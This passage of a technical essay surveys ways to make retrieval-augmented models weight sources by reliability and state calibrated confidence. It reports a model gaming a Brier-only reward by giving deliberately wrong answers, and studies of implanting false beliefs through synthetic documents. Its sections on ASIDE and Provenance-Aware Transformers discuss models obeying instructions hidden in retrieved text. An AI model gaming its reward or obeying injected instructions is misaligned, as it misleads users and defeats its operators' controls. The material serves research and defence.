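The label improves the score only where it is accurate and the writing style does not already reveal the type of source. Real collections are often closer to the bottom row, because blogs tend to be recognizable by their style. A model trained on such data may produce well-calibrated confidence by judging style alone, and then assign 0.9 to a forged city notice labeled 0.6. One remedy would be to rewrite the training documents in a uniform style, so that only the label distinguishes the sources.

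Even in the favourable case, the improvement is 0.0225 per claim. If the sources were right 90% and 10% of the time, it would be 0.16, about seven times as much. Training data with a wide range of reliability should therefore teach the model to use the label more quickly. The model also learns what the label means from the training data. If sources labelled 0.9 are right only 70% of the time in training, the model should learn to state 0.7, and its confidence will be miscalibrated if the operator later switches to a stricter rating company.

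Many developers train with a simpler reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This can teach a model which source to follow. Suppose the better-rated source is right in 85% of the training examples where two sources disagree. A model that follows it gets an average reward of 0.85, and one that follows the other source gets 0.15. But "The footbridge closed in 2019" and "The footbridge probably closed in 2019" get the same reward, so the model doesn't learn how confident to sound. If the only document is a blog post, the model has no other source to choose, and the label can't affect the reward for stating the date the post gives.

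Neither reward teaches attribution. Adding "according to one blog" doesn't change whether the date is correct or what probability the model states, so a developer who wants the model to name its sources has to reward that separately. The model can adjust selection, strength and attribution together, but it will learn to do so only if the training covers all three.

Swapping the labels on identical documents tests whether a model has learned to use them. The tester would first give the city record 0.9 and the blogs 0.6, then reverse the numbers and compare the two answers. Running a single document under both labels would also help. With training like the top row of the table, stated confidence should move from about 0.9 to about 0.6. If it stays at 0.75, the label is having no effect, and if it drops to 0.2, the label is having too much. Changing the label on an off-topic document should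 have no effect. An ordinary calibration test can't replace this one, because a model that assigns 75% confidence to everything is perfectly calibrated on this data.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two rewards in a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward is

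R = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With an honest confidence of q = p, the average reward works out at p². It grows as p grows, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For a lone blog post with p = 0.6, honest confidence earns 0.36 on average, whereas claiming certainty earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20.

The balance between the two terms matters because, with the Brier term alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that this happens in practice. A small Qwen model trained with only the Brier term got almost no questions right, even on easy mathematics problems that it solved 95% of the time when trained for correctness.

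Doubling the Brier term makes the average reward for honest confidence 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher reward on difficult questions. On the hardest questions in one dataset, accuracy fell from 21% to under 10%. A RAG system trained with this reward would be most likely to give up where its sources are weak, which is where a careful hedge would be most useful.

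Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each came with eight paragraphs, and they had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Training for correctness alone gave a calibration error of 0.37, and RLCR reduced it to 0.03. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% with correctness training and 62.1% with RLCR. On six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.46 with correctness training and 0.21 with RLCR, so the skill transferred, though less well.

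The paragraphs had no source ratings. The model learned to notice missing evidence and gaps in its own knowledge, but nobody tested whether it would lower its confidence for a poor source. RLCR also produces one confidence for the whole answer, though a paragraph about a footbridge might contain five claims from three sources. Tan and colleagues describe a related method that has the model give a confidence for each sentence and rewards each confidence separately, which is closer to what a RAG answer needs.

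### Attaching confidence to the evidence

RLCR leaves the model to work out how uncertain it should be. *Double-Calibration* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the evidence a numerical score before the model starts reasoning. Its system, DoublyCal, takes evidence from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "Spike is a sibling of Snoopy".

A small model, which they trained for the purpose, proposes a path through the graph and estimates how dependable it is. The training target for that estimate is

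(α + correct answers on the path) / (α + β + all answers on the path)

with α and β both set to 0.5 in their worked example, to avoid extreme values when there are few answers. Take the question of who Snoopy's brother is. The path "sibling of Snoopy" leads to Spike and Belle, of whom only Spike is right, so its confidence is 1.5/3 = 0.5. If the path also requires the sibling to be male, it leads only to Spike, and the confidence rises to 1.5/2 = 0.75.

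A larger model then reads the paths and their confidences in its prompt, and gives an answer with its own confidence. In the main tests, this model was GPT-3.5-turbo with no further training. Its calibration error on a standard set of questions was 4.5%. When the experimenters removed the confidences but kept the paths, the error rose to 20.6%, while the quality of the answers barely changed. The confidences in the prompt therefore affected how confident the model was in its answers, but had little effect on which answers it chose.

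The model seems to have done more than copy the paths' confidences. Using a path's confidence directly as the final confidence gave an error of about 21%. Given two paths rated 0.8, one to Martin Luther King's birthplace and one to his place of death, the model was asked where he grew up and assigned 0.8 to Atlanta and only 0.1 to Memphis.

This is encouraging because an untrained writer adjusted its stated confidence to fit numbers attached to the evidence. But those numbers measured how precisely a path leads to the answer, and every path came from the same database. A rating like "this blogger is right 60% of the time" is less directly tied to the question, so the model would have to infer what it implies for each claim.

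| Work | What the training covered | Role of source reliability |
|---|---|---|
| CAG | Labels showing relevance to the question | Only in the test on fake news |
| CONFACT | No training of the answering models | Descriptions and scores at test time |
| RLCR | Missing evidence and general uncertainty | None |
| DoublyCal | Precision of database paths, for the small model only | None |

None of these projects trained a writing model on ratings of how often a source is right. The evidence that such training would work is indirect. Models can learn to follow labels and to state their confidence honestly, and they can use confidence figures attached to evidence, but none of the projects combined these abilities for sources of uneven quality.

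### Labels met during training

Some experiments did train models on signs of reliability, but they tested what knowledge a model retains from training on labelled documents rather than how it uses labelled documents in a prompt.

The best known of them is *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2023. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings. They then fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen", together with separate definitions, such as "xyz means Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the other never did.

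In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions with the same two tags but no questions. In later tests, it had absorbed more from the definitions with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage showed which definitions were right, so the model must have carried over what it had learned about the tags. The paper calls this implicit meta-learning, because earlier training changed how the model learned later.

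The effect was small but consistent, and it disappeared when each tag was right half the time. Given the Brier argument, one would expect this of shuffled labels, although the training here used ordinary word prediction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found, but couldn't explain, that the model did even better on direct questions about the names when the definitions carried a tag that was new to it.

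Labels in plain English can have little effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents for each of several false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer notice also listed which parts were untrue. These notices weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Yet the model easily spotted the notices when asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

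The apparent quality of the sources hardly mattered either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, believable invented ones or none, and the model believed the false facts about equally in each case.

What the training rewarded can explain both sets of results. In the experiment with random tags, the tag predicted whether a definition would agree with other training examples. In the experiment with notices, training rewarded the model for predicting the text of the false documents, but never for disbelieving them. A notice that never affects what comes next is probably easy to ignore, however clear its meaning. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true, the model didn't go on believing them once the instruction was gone.

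A model may heed a "low reliability" label in a RAG prompt because, unlike a notice from training, the label is still in front of it when it writes. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a large difference of this kind. When they put a false fact in the prompt of an untrained eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model almost always named the prompt as the source if it went along with the fact. On simple questions, it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt only 9% of the time.

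They then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in the prompt, because they wanted it to treat facts in the prompt as its own knowledge. Training on 10,000 facts raised the 9% to 86%, even for facts the model hadn't trained on. Fine-tuning can therefore remove the attribution that a RAG system needs, so anyone who trains a model to use labels should check that it still attributes its claims to their sources.

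How training treats the documents could also matter. CAG's training scores only the model's response, so the model doesn't practise producing the documents' text, whereas in the experiments with false facts it did. Fine-tuning directly on a labelled collection, in the hope that the model would remember which parts to doubt, would be much riskier. The footbridge is probably a safer case than most, because a model is unlikely to have learned much about when one small bridge closed. Even after training, Sutradhar and Roger's model was more likely to believe the prompt when it concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, which the model had learned nothing else about.

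## The case for building the signal into the network

A model processes a reliability label in its prompt, such as "reliability 0.6", like any other text, and nothing in its design makes the rating affect the answer. A model can be trained to use labels, but CAG's results suggest that what it learns carries over only partly to ratings of sources. Supporters of the third view would build the rating into the computation that generates the answer from the documents, so that a less reliable source has less influence even if the model never learned what a label means.

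A signal inside the network can also accompany every token (the word or word fragment that a model reads and writes as a unit), so a date such as "2021" carries its source's rating wherever it appears in a document. A written label usually appears only once, at the top, and the model has to link a date several hundred words later back to it.

The other advantage is that a document can't forge the signal. Anyone can copy a written label such as CAG's into a web page. But if the software that assembles the prompt supplies the signal separately from the text, every token on that page gets the page's own signal, including the tokens in the copied label. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *ASIDE* for a network that separates instructions from other text. The system's design fixes each token's role, so markers inside a retrieved document can't change it.

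Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, explain why text markers can't offer a guarantee. A standard model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the same word gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. Suppose a detector must tell from the model's internal numbers alone whether a piece of text is trusted, and half of it is. Its lowest possible error rate is

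P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text look identical inside the model and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. Markers in the prompt don't remove the problem, because they are tokens in the same stream. The result doesn't cover networks that process trusted and untrusted text separately or block attention between them by type.

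This argument is about guarantees. Labels may still work well on ordinary pages that nobody has tampered with. An unforgeable tag can also be wrong, for instance after someone hacks the city's website.

### Mixing predictions from separate documents

The oldest way to weight documents inside the computation comes from the paper that gave RAG its name. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability. In RAG-Token, one of two designs that Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced, the model makes this prediction once for each document and then averages the results:

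p(y | x) ≈ ∏_i Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_{i−1})

Here x is the question, z a retrieved document and y_i the i-th token of the answer. The last factor is the model's prediction from that document alone, given the answer so far. The weights p(z | x) determine how much each document counts, and they add up to 1. Lewis and colleagues computed them from the similarity between question and document, so the weights measured relevance. But the formula works with any weights, and an engineer could use reliability ratings instead.

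For the footbridge, the ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 add up to 2.1. Dividing by that total gives the city record a weight of 0.43 and each blog 0.29. If the model is certain of each document's date when it reads that document alone, the blogs' date of 2021 gets a probability of 0.57 and the city's date of 2019 gets 0.43. For 2019 to be more probable, the city's rating would have to exceed 1.2, which is impossible because the rating is a share of correct answers and can't be more than 1.

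The average would be right if exactly one document were the proper one to write from and each document's weight were its chance of being that one. But a reliability rating is how often a source is right. A source that is right nine times in ten is still that reliable when the search finds two more blogs, yet its weight in the average falls with every document added. The fourth view's probability rule treats the ratings as chances of being right, and can put 2019 ahead.

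Averaging token by token can also produce a date that no source gives. Suppose the city record has March 2019, the first blog June 2021 and the second May 2021. March is the likeliest month, at 0.43 against 0.29 for each of the others. At the next step, the blogs still favour 2021, which wins by 0.57 to 0.43, and the answer reads "March 2021". Lewis and colleagues' other design, RAG-Sequence, avoids this by using one document for a whole answer and averaging only afterwards:

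p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · ∏_i p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_{i−1})

RAG-Token can switch documents from one token to the next, which is useful when facts are spread across them. In one example from the RAG paper, the model wrote a quiz question about Hemingway. One document had the most influence at the word "Sun", from *The Sun Also Rises*, and another at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the documents hardly differed in influence, apparently because the model knew the titles from training. Weighting the documents can't control such knowledge, because it is part of every prediction. On one set of questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document contained the answer.

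Mixing makes it easy to calculate how much each document contributed to each word. But the model has to run once per document for every token, and it processes each document separately, so it can't detect that one blogger quotes the city record or that both posts share a paragraph.

A recent descendant deals with some of these problems. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from the model's prediction with all the documents in the prompt and then adjust it:

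z = z_full + ε(z₊ − z₋)

Each z is a set of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The logits in z₊ come from the document with the highest confidence score, and those in z₋ come from the document with the lowest. The strength ε is the difference between these two confidence scores, capped at 1. A document's confidence score is the sum of the model's own estimate of whether the document contains enough to answer the question and a measure of how sharply the document points to one next token.

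The researchers tested the method on 568 questions about invented companies. For each question, only one document was correct and current, and the others were false, outdated or irrelevant. With five documents, the method raised a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 17.8% to 21.5%. On standard question sets, where documents rarely conflict, the gain was often below one percentage point.

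The score measures whether a document can answer the question, and all three footbridge documents can. The test also didn't cover conflicts between sources of unequal authority. If a reliability rating replaced the estimate of sufficiency, the gap for the footbridge would be about 0.3, and a second blog wouldn't count twice in the adjustment, which uses only the highest- and lowest-rated documents. When Li and colleagues removed the document-level estimate in a smaller model, accuracy with five documents fell by 6.3 points from 16.7%, whereas removing the token-level measure made almost no difference. A score for the whole document can therefore provide most of the benefit, but whether a reliability rating would do so as well is untested.

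### Scaling attention by credibility

Most current systems put all the documents in one prompt. In these systems, the natural place to intervene is attention, which the model uses to combine information from earlier tokens when computing the next one. Each layer of the network has several attention heads. Each head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information those tokens carry. If the blogs' tokens get smaller weights, less of their content reaches the answer.

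Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, did this without retraining the model. They first rescale the credibility scores so that the best document gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

s̄_k = (s_i − min S) / (max S − min S)

where s_i is the score of the document that token k belongs to and S is the set of scores. Tokens outside the documents, such as the question, get 1. Each attention weight A_k then becomes

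A*_k = A_k s̄_k / Σ_j A_j s̄_j

so that the weights still add up to 1. The table shows the effect on a head that at first gives 0.2 to the question, 0.2 to the city record and 0.3 to each blog. The last column multiplies by the raw ratings instead.

| Tokens | Before | With CrAM | With raw ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| City record | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Each blog | 0.30 | 0 | 0.24 |

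CrAM multiplies the blogs' attention by zero in this head. It would do the same if the city scored 0.90 and the blogs 0.88, because the multiplier depends only on where a score falls between the lowest and highest. Adding a useless fourth page rated 0.3 would raise the blogs' multiplier to 0.5, since 0.6 is halfway between 0.3 and 0.9. If all the scores are equal, or there is only one document, the formula divides zero by zero. Using the raw ratings avoids these problems, but in this example the blogs together get twice as much attention as the city.

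Applying the change to every head damages the model, so Deng and colleagues look for the heads that matter:

1. Take a question, several good documents and one false document that supports a wrong answer, and record the probability that the model gives the wrong answer.
2. Silence the false document in a single head, and record the probability again.
3. Average the drop over 100 questions for each head, and rank the heads by it.
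4. Use another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to change.

Most of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3 8B had almost no effect. Testing all of them takes about two minutes per question on one graphics processor. Deng and colleagues found that ten questions were enough for good results, which would cut the whole selection to about 43 minutes.

The tests used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Each question came with four Wikipedia passages and one false news story written by GPT-3.5. These are Llama 3 8B's results on Natural Questions, as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. "Ideal" scores were 10 for every Wikipedia passage and 1 for the false story. In the last column, GPT-3.5 scored the documents.

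| Documents and method | Ideal scores | GPT-3.5's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four good documents | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| One false document added | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Scores in the prompt | 29.9 | 24.2 |
| Low-scored documents excluded | not tested | 26.6 |
| CrAM | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| CrAM on every head | 22.4 | not tested |

Adding one false document to four good ones halved accuracy. With CrAM, the model did better on all five documents than it had on the four good ones alone, because the false documents often named the right answer in order to deny it, as in a claim that Einstein and not Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in physics. When Deng and colleagues blanked out the right answers in the false documents, CrAM's score fell to 33.8, about the same as with the four good documents alone.

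With ideal scores, a filter would also have left exactly those four documents and got 33.1, so attention scaling has little advantage over a filter when the scores are perfect. Its advantage is larger when the scores are imperfect. With scores from GPT-3.5, which rated a good document above a false one only about 80% of the time, CrAM beat exclusion by 1.4 to 4.5 points across three models and both sets of questions. Some of that lead may again come from answers revealed in the false stories, because the test with blanked-out answers used only ideal scores.

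With one to three false documents and ideal scores, CrAM on Llama 2 13B also consistently outperformed CAG, which Pan and colleagues had built from the same Llama and trained on relevance labels. Exact match penalises CAG's long answers, so Deng and colleagues also checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the output, and CrAM still did better in most cases.

These results date from 2024, and CrAM's lead over labels was already smallest on the newest model. With ideal scores on Natural Questions, the lead was 21.1 points for Llama 2 13B, which hardly responded to labels, and 7.0 for Llama 3 8B, which responded strongly. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison on questions that require several facts, using three models and three question sets. With ideal scores, putting the scores in the prompt beat CrAM in six of the nine combinations. With scores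 from a model, the prompt did better in seven, CrAM did better in one, and they tied in one. Excluding low-scored documents did about as well as the prompt. Jiang and colleagues blame scores that cover a whole document, and their own system, which scores individual facts and selects among them before the model writes, did better than both. Their results leave little reason to think that changing attention generally works better than putting the scores in the prompt.

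Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, point the same way. Their system needs no outside ratings, because it estimates credibility from how similar the documents are. It converts each document into an embedding and assumes that an ideal true document lies close to most of them. If δ_ij is the squared distance between documents i and j, then document i's squared distance from the ideal is

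e_i = ½(δ_ij + δ_ik − δ_jk)

for any two other documents j and k, and its credibility is 1/e_i. The system averages the scores from several embedding models and multiplies the attention on each document's tokens by its score, then rescales so that total attention stays the same.

Suppose the two blogs are 0.2 apart and each is 1.0 from the terse city record. The city record's distance is ½(1.0 + 1.0 − 0.2) = 0.9, and each blog's is ½(1.0 + 0.2 − 1.0) = 0.1. The method therefore rates each blog as nine times as credible as the city record, partly because the blogs are written in a similar style. Adila and colleagues accept that the method can favour unreliable documents when they are the majority, but consider such cases rare.

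They also tried putting the scores in the prompt, which beat changing the attention in 11 of 12 comparisons across four sets of short questions and three models. On Natural Questions, for example, Mistral 7B got 59.7% right with neither method, 61.4% with changed attention and 64.3% with scores in the prompt. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the prompt version asked the model several times, with scores from different embedding models, and kept the most typical answer.

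### Tagging tokens with their origin

CrAM and CrEst alter a finished model from outside. The alternative is to train the model to use a new kind of input, as ASIDE does to separate instructions from data. ASIDE splits the embedding of each data token (for example, a token in a retrieved document) into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees. The word "closed" then has one embedding in the operator's instructions and another in a web page. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train, but the model still needs fine-tuning to work with it.

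Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE with ordinary models that had the same fine-tuning, special markers around the data, and a prompt explaining which part was which. ASIDE raised a standard measure of how well a model separates instructions from data by 12 to 44 percentage points. They then gave the tokens of an instruction hidden in the data the embeddings ASIDE uses for real instructions. The model followed it almost twice as often, although the words were the same, which shows that the embeddings themselves affect behaviour.

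The ASIDE paper also compares its method with an older one that adds a learned offset to the embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could at first tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly with either method. In later layers, the classifier's accuracy fell to about the ordinary model's level with the offset method but stayed higher with ASIDE. A tag added only at the network's input can fade before it affects the output.

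Provenance-Aware Transformers, which Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, designed, apply the signal again in every layer. Software outside the model assigns each token to one of four classes, called rings:

| Ring | Origin of the token |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator's instructions |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user, and content the operator trusts |
| 3 | Untrusted external content |

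At the entrance, the network adds a learned embedding for the ring to the embedding of the token:

x_i = E_tok[t_i] + α · E_org[r_i]

where t_i is the token, r_i its ring and α a learned number that keeps the ring's share from fading. In every attention head, it then adds a number that depends only on the two rings involved:

a_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + B[r_i, r_j]

The first term is the usual attention score, which measures how well token j's key vector (k_j) matches token i's query vector (q_i), scaled using their dimension d. B is a learned 4×4 table. Before the second stage of training, most of its entries are zero, but those for attention from rings 1 and 2 to ring 3 are strongly negative.

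The model converts these scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, so adding B multiplies a token's weight by e^B before the division. With B at −5, an untrusted token keeps about 0.7% of its usual weight before the division. Adding the logarithm of 0.6 would multiply that weight by 0.6, as in the raw-ratings column above. The learned bias is therefore mathematically similar to the scaling in CrEst, but the network trains with the bias and can adapt to it. This may be why changing every head works here but harmed CrAM.

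The designers built the system to stop the model from following instructions in retrieved text. They trained it first on 105,000 ordinary tasks and then on 60,200 examples. In about two-fifths of those examples, external text contained a hidden instruction that the right answer ignored. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B followed such hidden instructions on a test similar to the training data and on three unfamiliar ones.

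| Model | Similar test | Unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.5% | 17.2–24.1% |
| Trained on the second-stage examples, no rings | 0.8% | 0.3–8.6% |
| Provenance-Aware Transformer | 0.7% | 0–0.03% |
| The same, with the attention bias switched off | 72.0% | 67.6–89.7% |

Training alone was enough for familiar cases, but unfamiliar ones also needed the rings. This is good evidence that a signal built into the network can generalize beyond its training examples. Almost all of the protection came from the attention bias, but the embeddings might still be useful on their own in a model trained without it.

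### What grading factual trust would take

The results provide little evidence about how the system would handle facts, because it puts all retrieved text that the operator doesn't specifically trust in ring 3. The city record and both blogs would all be in that ring, and the network would suppress them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate documents in ring 3 are suppressed along with hidden instructions. If the operator moved all three sources to ring 2, the model would treat them alike again. If the operator moved only the city record, the network would act as a filter and suppress the blogs.

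The design allows more rings. ASIDE could also use further rotations, but the paper leaves that to future work. One ring might hold sources that are correct about 90% of the time and another those that are correct about 60% of the time. An engineer could also calculate the bias directly from the rating, which would allow fine distinctions and let the operator change a rating without retraining.

Each token would need two tags, though, because authority to give instructions and reliability about facts are different properties, and adding levels to one scale wouldn't separate them. The model should rely on the city record for dates but never follow instructions in it. It should follow the user's instructions, even though the user may be wrong about when the bridge closed. Since the software tags stretches of text rather than whole documents, it could give a council notice quoted in a blog post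 a higher factual rating than the rest of the post, if something had checked the quotation.

The training examples would also have to change. In the existing ones, the right answer is the same whether or not the untrusted text is there. To teach a model to grade facts, the examples must have right answers that vary with the tag. For the same document, the answer might change from "The footbridge closed in 2021" to "According to one blog, the footbridge closed in 2021". As with written labels, the style of the text must not reveal its source.

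A blog's tag is also lost when the model copies "2021" from the blog into its notes or the first sentence of its answer, because the copied token belongs to ring 1, the model's own output. Later sentences can attend to it freely, and nothing marks it as a blogger's claim. A long answer could therefore begin with a doubtful date and later treat it as established, unless other software passed the tag on to the words that came from the blog.

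Finally, all of these methods require access to the model's internal computation, which companies that rent out models rarely give. An operator with an open model can try attention scaling in an afternoon, but Zhang and colleagues used eight large graphics processors to train their models. On general requests, their trained Llama and Qwen models did about as well as the originals or better, while Mistral did somewhat worse. Those requests didn't test whether a model could still make good use of a retrieved document.

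### Less influence is not a weaker statement

Even a perfect weighting of sources changes which claim the model is likely to make more readily than how firmly it makes it. If the model would write "probably" before the year 2% of the time when given only the city record or only either blog, then any weighted average of the three predictions is also 2%. The disagreement between the sources appears only at the next step, where the model gives one year a probability of 0.57 and the other 0.43. By then it is too late to write "probably" before the year, and the model writes the more likely year without its probability.

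Attention scaling can make the answer sound more certain than it should. When CrAM reduces attention to the blogs to zero, the heads it changes receive only the city's date, and the model is less likely to mention any disagreement. The sentence becomes "The footbridge closed in 2019", as it would if a filter had removed the blogs.

A lone blog post rated 0.6 is harder to handle. RAG-Token gives it a weight of 1 whatever its rating, because the weights must add up to 1. In contrastive decoding, the same document is both best and worst, so the adjustment is zero, and CrAM's formula is undefined. A learned bias still reduces the post's influence, because attention can shift to the question and instructions. But the model then has less evidence to use, and may answer from what it learned in training or state 2021 with no more hedging than before.

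To write "One blog gives 2021, but there is no official record to confirm it", a model needs both the post's content and a signal that its source is weak. An origin embedding could supply that signal, but a strong attention bias would hide the content. A network meant to match its wording to the reliability of its sources might therefore keep the embedding, soften the bias and train with a reward for honest confidence. The label-swapping test for written labels would work here too, using the same post with two different origin embeddings. Existing experiments don't show whether the wording would change, because they counted correct answers or obeyed instructions. The exact-match scoring that Deng and colleagues used would have marked "probably 2019" wrong even if the correct answer was 2019.

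## The case for computing each claim's trust outside the model

The first three approaches leave the writing model to decide how firm a sentence sounds. Supporters of the fourth would give that decision to separate software, which would take five steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Find the documents that support or contradict each claim.
3. Group the documents that repeat the same original report.
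4. Combine the ratings by a fixed formula into a probability for each claim.
5. Add that probability to the sentence, or a word that matches it, and name the sources.

The best argument for computing trust outside the model is that people can check every number, which they can't do when a model chooses a word like "probably" by itself. If an answer says that a footbridge "probably" closed in 2019, a reader who doubts it can see which documents the software counted, how it rated each one and how it combined the ratings. They can then correct any wrong rating and redo the calculation.

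The method also handles a claim supported only by a blog post from a source rated 0.6, the case that gives the other approaches the most trouble. The claim gets a probability of 0.6 however official the post sounds, and the software already has a record of which source to name. Because each claim gets its own number, a paragraph can state one date firmly and hedge the next. The method works with rented models, and an operator who changes a source's rating can update old answers without running the model again.

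Asking the model to do the same reasoning is less dependable. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares models' handling of repeated and dependent evidence with the exact probabilities, and reports that an instruction in the prompt can make a model give less weight to evidence that is not a copy. When the copies are identified, a formula leaves the other documents at full weight.

### The rule for two rival answers

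Suppose the footbridge closed in either 2019 or 2021. The software asks how likely the three documents would be to give the years they do in each case:

| Document | If 2019 is right | If 2021 is right |
|---|---|---|
| City record gives 2019 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| First blog gives 2021 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Second blog gives 2021 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All three (product) | 0.144 | 0.036 |

The first product is four times the second, so 2019 is four times as likely as 2021 and has a probability of 0.80. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In terms of odds, it reads

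odds of 2019 = prior odds × ∏_for r/(1 − r) ÷ ∏_against r/(1 − r)

where r is a source's reliability, the first product covers sources that give 2019 and the second covers those that give 2021. The prior odds are how much likelier 2019 was than 2021 before anyone read the documents, here 1. The city record contributes 0.9/0.1 = 9 and each blog 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the odds are 9 to 2.25.

If one blogger copied the other, the second post adds no evidence. The odds become 9 to 1.5, and the probability of 2019 rises to 0.86. If there is an even chance that one copied the other, the probability is 0.84.

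The rule assumes that the ratings are accurate for this kind of claim, that the sources err independently once copies are removed, that both years were equally likely beforehand, and that a mistaken source must give the other year. When mistaken sources could give many different years, two independent blogs are unlikely to give the same wrong one, so their agreement is stronger evidence. If there are N possible years, all equally likely beforehand, and a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of the wrong ones, the odds of 2019 against 2021 are 4/(N − 1). The two years are therefore equally likely if there are five possible years, and the odds are 9 to 4 in favor of 2021 if there are ten.

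If one blogger copied the other, however, the odds favor 2019 by 6 to 1 for any N. With ten possible years, whether the bloggers are independent therefore affects both which year the answer should give and how firmly to state it. Real mistakes are rarely random, because people tend to confuse a closure with another event, such as the demolition, so the correct odds probably fall between these cases.

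### Finding out who copied whom

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that combining evidence reliably requires information about provenance and dependence in addition to source labels and stated confidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an evaluating model is prompted to identify where each cited source's support for the main claim ultimately comes from, which the paper calls the "evidence root". The model groups the citations by root, and the answer passes only if there are at least two roots. A page that only summarises what several outlets reported has no root of its own.

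If both bloggers link to the same forum post, they should count as one source. The software should then use the forum post's reliability, lowered a little for copying errors, because the bloggers' general record no longer matters much. If neither blogger says where they got the date, the evaluator can only guess.

One could follow the Admiralty Code and not count two reports as confirming each other until someone has ruled out copying. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't always make the answer more cautious. It prevents two copied blogs from outweighing the city, but it also raises the probability of 2019 from 0.80 to 0.86 because it removes evidence against the city.

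### Claims that need two sources to be right

Some claims combine facts from different documents. Suppose an answer reads "The footbridge closed three years before its replacement opened", with the closing year from the city record and the opening year from one of the blogs. The claim is true only if both years are right, unless two errors happen to cancel out. If the sources err independently, the probability that both years are right is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is lower than either source's rating.

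If the same two sources had agreed on a single date, the odds would have been 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. The same ratings can therefore make a claim almost certain or only slightly more likely than not, depending on whether the second source confirms the first or supplies another fact that the claim needs. Software that only counts citations treats both cases the same. Probability also falls quickly as a conclusion depends on more facts. A conclusion that needs five facts, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.59.

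Label propagation computes an output's label from the labels of its inputs. A simple version passes on the lowest rating. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) similarly sets the risk of a whole answer to the risk of its weakest link. For the footbridge, passing on the lowest rating would give 0.6, the highest value the combined claim could have. If the two sources' errors never coincided, the value would be 0.5. The weakest-link rule is therefore slightly optimistic for two facts and much too optimistic for a long chain.

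### Turning conflict into uncertainty

A probability of 0.5 can mean that there is no evidence or that strong evidence on both sides balances out. An answer should describe these situations differently. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguishes them by assigning part of the total belief to ignorance. This is the part that the evidence doesn't justify assigning to any particular answer.

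Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, applied it to retrieved documents. A small model, Llama 3 8B, reads each passage, extracts any answer it contains and gives each candidate answer an evidence score of zero or more. The system merges different wordings of the same answer and converts the scores into belief and ignorance:

b_j = e_j / S,  u = M / S,  S = M + Σ_j e_j

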